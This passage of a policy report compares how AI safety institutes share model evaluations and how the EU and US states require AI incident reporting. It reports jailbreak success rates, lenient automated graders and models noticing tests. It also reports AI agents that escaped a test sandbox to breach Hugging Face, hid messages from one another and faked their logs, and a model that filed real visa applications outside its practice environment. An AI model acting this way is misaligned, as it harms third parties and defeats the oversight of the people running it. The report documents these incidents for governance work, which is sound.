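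### What a regulator cannot borrow

Before approving a medicine, the regulator needs someone who understands WHO's report well enough to notice when it doesn't fit local conditions. For example, patients may have other illnesses or take other treatments, and clinics may lack refrigerators. The country also needs a law that lets the regulator use a foreign assessment but still refuse a product that the assessment supports. After approval, the regulator needs someone to process changes for as long as the medicine stays on sale.

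WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) lists further tasks that other authorities can't do for a country, including monitoring side effects, checking products on the market, and overseeing local factories and distributors. If a distributor stores a sound medicine in a hot warehouse, or a criminal sells chalk tablets in a copy of its box, WHO's inspectors won't see it when they visit the original factory. The national regulator has to collect samples from shops and clinics and get a laboratory to test them, and it needs the power to order a recall.

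## How AI safety institutes share evaluations

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, are still trying to get their tests to agree. This is a more basic problem than checking that a product is the one that was assessed, which medicines regulators relying on WHO's assessments can already do. Ten of the institutes belong to an international network that ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 and issued guidance in July 2026. In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same reading test, and its scores differed by up to nine points. The network's publications mostly describe methods and contain few findings about particular models that a regulator elsewhere could use.

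### Ten members with different aims

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents the change as a new focus on the science of evaluation. The institute coordinates the network for 2026.

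Members give different reasons for taking part. The British institute wants shared ways of understanding AI so that people can trust and adopt it. Australia wants safety checks that also work for people who don't speak English, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is more openly competitive. Its member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST and takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which adds that CAISI will advocate for American interests in the network.

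These aims hardly conflict when members discuss how to score a maths test, but they might if the network had to judge whether an American company's model was safe enough for Kenyan banks.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading, and performance in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore |
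| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages, and hacking skills | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Agents, July 2025 | Unnamed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking skills | Singapore, United Kingdom |

### One model, three scores

For the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model anyone can download. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer. The scores come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

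| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On the maths test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. After they corrected for these, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

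The reading scores differed for another reason. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of the teams had made a mistake. The American score shows what the model can do with careful prompting, and the British score is closer to what an ordinary user might get. The margins of error don't account for these differences in prompting. Each is less than half a point, but the two scores are 9.4 points apart, so a reader who saw only one score would trust it far too much.

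### What the automated graders missed

For the multilingual exercise, Singapore's institute gave two models prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, as well as prompts meant to trick them into ignoring their instructions. The full set had 699 prompts per language, but some languages were tested with only part of it. Another AI model graded the answers, and then people at the participating institutes checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's.

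On average, safeguards were a little weaker outside English, but some gaps were large. The Japanese team found that attempts to trick one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, so a regulator in Tokyo who relied on the English result would have badly underestimated the risk.

The automated grader disagreed with people on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Often the tested model began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted the answer because of the warning. In Kiswahili, the grader classed an answer that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal.

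A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness. Japan's institute published detailed counts for 800 of the Japanese answers. People and the grader disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable in 59 cases, or 7%. In all 59, the grader accepted an answer that people had judged unacceptable. People had judged only 111 answers unacceptable, so the grader missed more than half of them. The true disagreement may be larger, because the people checking could see the grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them.

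The agent exercise was harder to grade. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out a task in several steps. Singapore's institute gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a request to post messages from a file where one message included a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates, based on people's judgements, of about 46% for the larger model and 23% for the smaller one.

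An agent could fail this exercise by doing something dangerous, by refusing a harmless task, or by being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks failed during execution. The overall pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence, and the French team recommended reporting each type of task separately.

Two other models graded the agents. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Both tended to be too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and both models classified the request as harmless. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories. The disagreement rates were higher than in the multilingual exercise, but the models and tasks had changed. The organisers also kept the models' verdicts on a separate sheet this time,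 which may have made people more willing to disagree with them.

### What it takes to rely on another institute's score

The pilot suggests that institutes can reproduce each other's results if they share code and logs. A published percentage is much less useful. If a regulator accepted only models that scored at least 95% on the maths test, Llama would fail on Singapore's first score and pass on the corrected one. The British score of 94.8 ± 0.6 would not settle whether Llama met the threshold.

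Agreement between institutes doesn't prove that a score is right. In the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, the instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Every institute that used this test would repeat the error. The published conclusions also need checking against the data. Seah and colleagues find in their detailed analysis that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, which make answers more random, but in their summary they attribute the decline to Model F.

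Chance also affects the scores. On 45 of 79 hacking tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The fraud and data-leak results came from a single run in each language, so a second run could have produced different scores.

Readers of a shared evaluation also have to consider local law and language. Canada's reviewers noticed that one prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so an answer that failed the test elsewhere could be legal there.

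Network members agreed in 2026 that evaluations should be transparent and, in principle, repeatable. This helps institutes that have the engineers and computers to rerun a test. An authority that can't rerun an AI test has to trust the institute that ran it, whereas regulators that accept foreign chemical tests can rely on government inspectors to check the laboratory.

Shared tools make evaluations easier to check. In the multilingual exercise, the British institute ran the hacking tests with Inspect, its own open-source software, and members also used it to study the logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this common format saved review time compared with the pilot.

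### Guidance on testing and disclosure

Members met in Seoul in July 2026, as they completed their first best practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for evaluators outside government and the AI companies who use existing tests with automated grading. The main steps are:

1. Decide why the test is necessary and define the ability it should measure.
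2. Choose suitable questions, and check whether they have become too easy or have leaked into models' training data.
3. Adjust the instructions and settings on one part of the questions, and keep a separate part, typically 20–30%, for the final result.
4. Try a small run before the full one, and keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions.
5. Read transcripts to find errors, cheating and signs that the model has noticed the test.

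To keep results comparable, the network advises scoring every model in the same way but allowing different instructions if the aim is to find each model's best performance. By this standard, both approaches to the reading test in the pilot were legitimate, as long as each institute recorded which one it used.

The document doesn't cover agents, attempts to break through safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Interpretation may matter more to a regulator with few staff, which can read a score but may not know what it means for a hospital or a bank.

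In February 2026, members still considered it an open question what evaluators should share. Canada's institute recommends openness by default in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. It advises evaluators to disclose the purpose, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result, any conflict of interest, and how uncertain a score is. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly could plausibly score from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

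The guidance recommends withholding dangerous content, such as detailed methods for defeating safeguards or questions about making weapons. Evaluators can instead describe how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps give harmless examples. They should also keep many other test questions private, because developers may train later models on anything public.

Canada distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. This is a sensible compromise, but it can make results harder for others to rely on. If an institute keeps most of its questions secret, outsiders can't check whether they were good. Other institutes would need private access to check them, and a small regulator without that access would have to accept the result on trust.

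### A shared evaluation record

The network's advice and Canada's guidance together supply most of the fields a registry of AI evaluations would need. The example uses Singapore's maths result from the pilot. "Missing" means the published report doesn't give the detail.

| Field | Singapore's GSM8K result |
|---|---|
| Evaluator, and any ties to the developer | Singapore AI Safety Institute; ties missing |
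| Purpose | To compare testing methods between institutes |
| Model and version | Llama-3.1 405B |
| Host and serving details | Missing |
| Test and its version | GSM8K; version missing |
| Instructions | Eight worked examples, with step-by-step reasoning |
| Settings, such as temperature and length limit | Missing |
| Safeguards switched on or off | Missing |
| Number of questions and attempts | Missing |
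| Scoring | Exact match with the correct answer |
| Human checks | Three institutes reviewed transcripts together |
| Result and uncertainty | 96.2%; margin missing |
| Signs of cheating or test awareness | Missing |
| Known limits | Test probably too easy to separate strong models |
| Location of code and logs, and who may see them | Shared between the three institutes; wider access missing |
| Date of test | October–November 2024 |
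| Corrections | First score was 89.9%; the teams then fixed problems with answer extraction and length limits |
| Changes that should prompt a new test | Missing |

The three teams recorded their settings during the pilot, so Singapore may be able to fill many of these gaps. A regulator outside the network can't fill them from the published report. Neither guide proposes the last field, but a registry would need it so that readers know when to stop using a record.

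Eighteen fields would take time to complete, though testing software could fill in several of them automatically. Members have agreed that non-specialists should be able to understand an evaluation's main findings, so a registry would also need a plain-language summary.

### Methods in public, findings perhaps in private

Only the pilot report links scores to a named model. For the multilingual exercise, members named Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but didn't say which scores belonged to which model. For the agent exercise, they didn't name the models. In 2025 the network also warned against treating the multilingual and hacking tests as evidence of whether a model was unsafe or ready for release. These reports are therefore useful to people who design tests but of little help to a regulator deciding about a product.

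Members may exchange more in private. Canada's guidance lists fellow members among the bodies that could securely receive details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards, but this isn't evidence that anyone has sent such details.

What the institutes can share depends largely on the terms under which developers allow testing. Scale AI, which worked with the American institute on new tests, described a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could test its model once and share the results with the network "if desired". As with WHO's reports on medicines, sharing would depend on the company's consent. Some developers may have agreed to different terms with the institutes.

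*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the programmes through which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give outside researchers access to models or computing power. In December 2025, none of the commercial programmes had disclosed its rules on what researchers may publish. Government institutes may have negotiated better terms, but researchers' experience suggests that evaluators can't assume they will be allowed to share their results.

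The network's exercise reports and guidance leave these points unknown:

- which model earned which score in the multilingual and agent exercises;
- whether members exchange unpublished findings about particular models;
- what developers allow members to pass on to one another;
- whether any member has changed a decision because of another member's result.

### How quickly a result goes out of date

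An AI test result remains accurate for the model version and settings tested, but it may stop describing the product people use if the developer releases a new version or a hosting company changes how it runs the old one. According to the network's best practice document, hosts may limit how much text a model can handle, or compress the model to save computing power, and either change can alter its abilities.

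Better testing can change a result even if the model stays the same, as when Singapore's maths score for Llama rose by more than six points. Conclusions about methods can also go out of date. In the agent exercise, doubling the amount of text that models could process per hacking task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models, and the network now refers evaluators to British work in which higher token limits did raise success rates on such tasks.

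Tests become less useful as models improve or learn the answers in training. The network thought that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably already too easy in 2024 to tell strong models apart.

A model may seem safe in a test only because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. Canada's team found that agents often started harmful tasks in Farsi but couldn't finish them because they failed to use the tools. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A regulator that relied on an old Farsi result could therefore underestimate the risk from more capable models.

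The joint exercises have not kept up with this pace. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, whose results were by then 15 months old. A registry could mark a record as out of date whenever the model, host or tools change, and set a review date in case nobody reports a change.

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, a user asked an agent to invent an identity and apply for a US Social Security number. The agent did so but described the task as a simulation and advised using such simulations responsibly. Among the English results, at least two from the larger model and five from the smaller one showed this awareness. The true number may be higher, because a model can detect a test without mentioning it.

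Test awareness makes a result hard to interpret because it can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. An agent that thinks its tools are fake may do things it would refuse to do with a real bank account, or it may behave especially well because it expects someone to be watching. Some of the simulated tools were crude enough to give the test away, so making them more realistic would help. The network advises evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses and to discuss how it might affect the result. Readers still can't correct the score, because nobody knows what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

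### What Kenya and other members contribute and receive

Adan and colleagues reviewed the published reports and found that eight of the ten members had run models in at least one exercise. Kenya and Canada had not, as far as the reports show.

In the multilingual exercise, Kenya's institute checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. It found that some answers mixed Kiswahili with English, and that models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer before refusing. In the agent exercise, it wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and helped analyse the hacking tests. Singapore's institute ran Kenya's tasks on its own system, and other members used them too. The team that prepared the Hindi version replaced references to the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which Indian readers would know.

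In return, Kenya received guides for checking answers, detailed results in one of its national languages, and co-author credit for its staff. It also gained some influence over what the network tests. But Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to rerun the agent exercise or continue it independently. They see this as a lack of control that more resources on the same terms wouldn't fix.

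The argument for a lack of control is plausible but incomplete. Canada is rich and had a similar role, so poverty alone can't explain who runs the models. Either country may have chosen to specialise in language work, and the reports may leave out some of their work. Singapore's institute also added the prompts and scoring methods from the multilingual exercise to Moonshot, its open-source testing software, so anyone with enough computing power can use them on a new model.

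Computing power may be the harder problem. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power. Some useful evaluations need very little. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours on high-end processors for a study of speech recognition in two African languages, with money from an American foundation. Testing agents takes much more computing power, because each task can involve many steps and several attempts.

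A small institute can also save money by testing less. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a result will inform, ask which findings would change that decision, and run a quick test before committing to a larger one. Australia has drawn on outside experts, including a university institute and several specialist research groups. Kenya could combine these approaches, for example by working with a local university to run its ten fraud tasks on each new model that Kenyan banks plan to use. It would need access to those models and permission to share the results with the banks.

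## AI incident reporting under the law in 2026

During an OpenAI test in the summer of 2026, AI agents that were supposed to stay in a closed environment reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI notified the European Union. California, where the company is based, has a law on reporting AI incidents, but officials said the breach fell below the law's threshold.

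The EU and California require developers to report some AI incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. But other governments and developers learned about most of the year's incidents from company announcements and the press.

### Who must report, and how soon

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the main rules in Europe and the United States. The table also draws on the text of California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), available from CounselStack, and on *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), which describes the federal plans.

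| Rules | Who reports what | To whom | How fast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most advanced) models: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
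| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers: essentially the same incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |
| US federal process | AI developers: incidents involving their models | Federal officials | "Immediately" | White House demand since October 2026; process still in design |

In California, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

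The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models sets more precise deadlines than the Act. Companies that sign the version the Commission published in July 2025 promise to file a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

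The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. So for now, the reporting duty falls much more on the companies that build the largest models than on those that sell products made with them.

The three American states define a critical safety incident in the same way. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers models that deceive their developer. A report in California needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the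 incident involved internal use of a model.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

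The federal process is newer and less certain. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a way for them to do this. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts, so the demand seems to depend on the companies' cooperation.

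The day after that meeting, NIST and two federal security agencies published guidance on a narrower problem, "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An event can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an outsider tricks a model into misbehaving. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the agencies. It is much broader than the state definitions, but companies don't have to follow it.

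### Who learned what about the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards for the test and cut the agents off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
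|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detected irregular activity |
| June–July | Agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a breach by an autonomous AI agent |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible |
| 10 August | A California official said the breach fell below the state's threshold |
| 24 August | The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to AI developers |
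| Late August | Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published an outside investigation |
| October | The Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic |

KQED reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its test. California officials received no mandatory report, so the state had to rely largely on what the companies and investigators published. The state's attorney general later announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

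Only the deception category could have covered the breach. It applies only when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in doing so shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that the first condition was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They thought the second was arguably met, since the test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment and nobody had planned an attack on a real company. The third looked hardest to meet, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

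METR's investigation later found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. This makes deception more plausible, but California's official had given his judgement more than two weeks earlier. The third condition might still have excluded the breach, but the order of events supports one of Arnold and Llerena's main complaints, that a developer may need the results of an investigation to know whether it has to file the report that would prompt the investigation.

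OpenAI had reported a serious incident to the EU's AI Office by early September, when Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the law required the report. The AI Office found the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked about security, external evaluation and how they monitored the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story. The office could demand answers because its enforcement powers had begun on 2 August. The first formal requests came three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

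Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Fischer and Presta say the Act's definition of a serious incident is arguably too narrow to cover it, because it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches but aren't binding. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

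OpenAI hasn't reported consistently. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Informal contact may let a regulator ask questions, but it doesn't produce a standardized record that others could search.

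Other countries had no comparable right to be told about the breach, though their officials could read the public announcements and probably did. In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this breach to tell the Australian government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. With a named national focal point, OpenAI would at least have known where to send the notice.

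Developers seem to have made better use of the news. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that companies quickly identified incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The timing suggests that they read about the breach and then searched their own records. If so, they clearly used information about the incident, but it came from a public announcement rather than a registry.

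Public announcements depend on companies' willingness to make them. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google told the public almost two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Twenty visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stranger but much less damaging incident. It had told a model under test to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and used it to file 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Hoefer reports that the department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

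The applications would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the state laws, because they injured nobody and there is no sign that the model deceived Anthropic. They don't clearly meet the EU's definition either. But Hoefer thinks they look like a control incident under the federal guidance, because the model was required to stay in a practice environment but entered a live government service.

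A small immigration office abroad could learn more from this episode than from many serious ones. Any government with an online form may receive applications from a confused AI agent, and its staff could check for them with little effort if they knew what to look for. The state laws would not require a warning about such applications to reach anyone.

Anthropic also disclosed that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the roughly two-month delay came before detection, so a requirement to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved a few days at most. In the Australian case, most of the delay came after OpenAI knew about the breach. Deadlines can shorten the delay after discovery, but like clinics in the Ituri Ebola outbreak, companies need better monitoring to detect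 incidents sooner.

### GovAI's seven changes

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends seven changes to the rules in the EU and the American states.

Two of the changes would widen developers' duty to report, adding near misses as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Arnold and Llerena make a similar case for models that are not yet public, which may be more capable than released ones and have fewer safeguards, as the models in OpenAI's test did. A law that concentrates on released products would not cover them. Including near misses would also avoid much of the argument about whether an event was harmful enough to count.

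GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI allowed outside investigators in on limited terms. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report explains much more about the agents' behaviour than about the company's. A regulator with the power to order an investigation could set its scope without the company's agreement.

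Investigators also need to know whose agent did what. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions, as well as rules requiring developers to preserve certain data. In the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI made the connection days after the victim knew that an AI agent had attacked it, and the agents had tampered with some of the evidence. The federal guidance already advises companies to keep logs that are hard to alter, but this is voluntary.

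The sixth proposal is to test safe harbours, which would give developers some protection from penalties in return for early and candid reports, much as aviation's confidential scheme does for pilots. GovAI's suggestion of a trial makes sense because nobody yet knows how much leniency AI companies would need. If the protection were too broad, a company could escape the consequences of reckless testing by reporting early.

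Finally, developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, regulators would check that they had fixed it, and other companies would receive the lessons. GovAI points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. Sharing them may do the most to get reports used. But nuclear plants have exchanged reports for decades and still repeat some of one another's failures, so sending out a report is not enough unless someone checks what the recipients change.

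California may adopt part of this programme. On 18 November the state released recommendations for expanded incident reporting, independent oversight and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would need further action to become binding. OpenAI, which opposed a stricter Californian bill in 2024, now also wants SB 53 strengthened.

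### Lawsuits, cost and too many reports

A candid report can hurt the company that writes it. Hoefer notes that it may contain what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to know, including what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information may also attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

California exempts incident reports from its public records law. This keeps them from journalists and competitors who request them, but doesn't necessarily stop a court from ordering a company to hand over its own documents. The state's attorney general can also pass reports to other authorities, so a developer can hardly regard the scheme as separate from enforcement. A safe harbour would address this more directly. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports in some cases, so that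 a company is not punished for finding problems when it looks carefully for them. That would make it harder for investigators to work out what went wrong, so it suits minor events better than serious ones.

The second objection is that reporting takes time and work. In slides for a NIST workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, cautioned against deadlines that leave too little time for thorough analysis. Engineers who are still containing a breach have more urgent work than filling out a long form. Tighter deadlines may also have contributed to poorer documentation in drug companies' 15-day reports.

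A law can avoid much of this by asking for a brief notice at once and a full report later. SB 53 already lets developers amend their reports, and its four questions should take little time to answer. Fischer and Presta report that, in the Australian case, OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation, which supports requiring a quick first notice. For less urgent events, Arnold and Llerena prefer periodic reports. Full investigations will remain expensive however long companies have to write them up, which is a reason to limit them to the most serious incidents.

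The risk of over-reporting is harder to dismiss, especially if near misses count as reportable. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. As a hypothetical example, if a developer ran a million agent tasks a month and one in a thousand crossed a boundary without doing harm, it would have 12,000 near misses a year. That is 150 times the number of reports the nuclear exchange receives annually from all its members.

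No state agency could read that many accounts closely. But a regulator could ask for monthly totals of the routine cases and separate reports only when a failure is new or could have done serious damage. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to refine the categories as they learn, so that companies can stop reporting events that are already well understood. Statistics could also help choose which reports to read, as they do for VigiBase, but the reports would need to share a common form, and Matias and Zhang point out that there are no agreed standards for AI incidents.

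In its slides, the Forum also warns that developers may share less information informally if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum runs its own channel for companies to exchange details of weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities, so it has an interest in keeping that channel outside mandatory reporting. The concern is still reasonable. Rules could protect informal exchanges by basing the duty to report on the incident itself, so that a company has the same duty whether or not it has told its competitors.

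Matias and Zhang worry more about the incidents that none of these laws would cover. New York identifies frontier models partly by the computing power and money spent on training them, so the law may not cover a smaller model that runs an autonomous agent. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download also can't see what happens when others use it. Matias and Zhang recommend collecting reports from everyone who deploys models and making it easier to report. This would uncover more incidents, but a small agency would have to handle reports from many more sources.

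### What governments have published

No authority in the EU or the United States is known to have published a list of the AI incident reports it has received. Outsiders have learned about individual cases when officials answered questions, as they did at California's August hearing and in reply to Euractiv's enquiry about RubyGems.

California will probably be the first to publish anything. From 1 January 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must report yearly to the legislature and the governor, giving anonymised totals and nothing that would endanger trade secrets or security. The report may contain very little. Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the state's threshold, and the chair of the legislature's privacy committee said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An empty report would therefore reflect the state's definition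 more than the safety of AI. Because only a few companies build frontier models, readers might also be able to guess which one was responsible for an unusual case.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. It was written for a programme of the World Internet Conference. Its contributors, many of them Chinese, include government advisers and people from universities and companies.

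| Arrangement | Share of countries where it is relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and standards | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards | About 40% |
| Cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Reporting incidents and sharing near misses | About a quarter |

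A quarter of the 24 countries is about six. The study rates countries' arrangements, so a government could score well before it had received or shared any reports. The sample also includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries, too few to show how low-capacity regulators are faring. Still, the gap between joining international bodies and exchanging information about incidents is striking. Notifying other countries of an incident may expose a company or a ministry to embarrassment, while officials can attend a meeting without that risk.

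### What authorities may pass abroad

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their borders. Existing laws give them only limited ways to obtain reports that another authority holds.

SB 53 lets California's attorney general or emergency office pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Before sending anything, they must weigh risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law doesn't mention foreign authorities. A warning could still reach an ally through the federal government, but state officials and then federal officials would have to choose to forward it. Other state laws restrict the sharing of companies' internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena cite Illinois as a state where useful information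 could end up confined to a state agency.

California might receive fewer reports if the federal process develops. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard in place of its own, and that standard need not require reports to the state. A single national collection point could make sharing warnings abroad easier, but the published federal plans that Hoefer describes concern reports to American agencies.

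The EU has a clearer legal route for sharing incident reports with other countries. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with foreign authorities with which they have confidentiality agreements. A regulator in Nairobi would have to negotiate an agreement, show that it could protect the information, and then persuade European officials that it needed a particular report.

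The AI Office could spare small regulators that negotiation by offering a standard confidentiality agreement, as WHO does for its medicine assessments.

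## Public AI incident databases and the proposed international pilot

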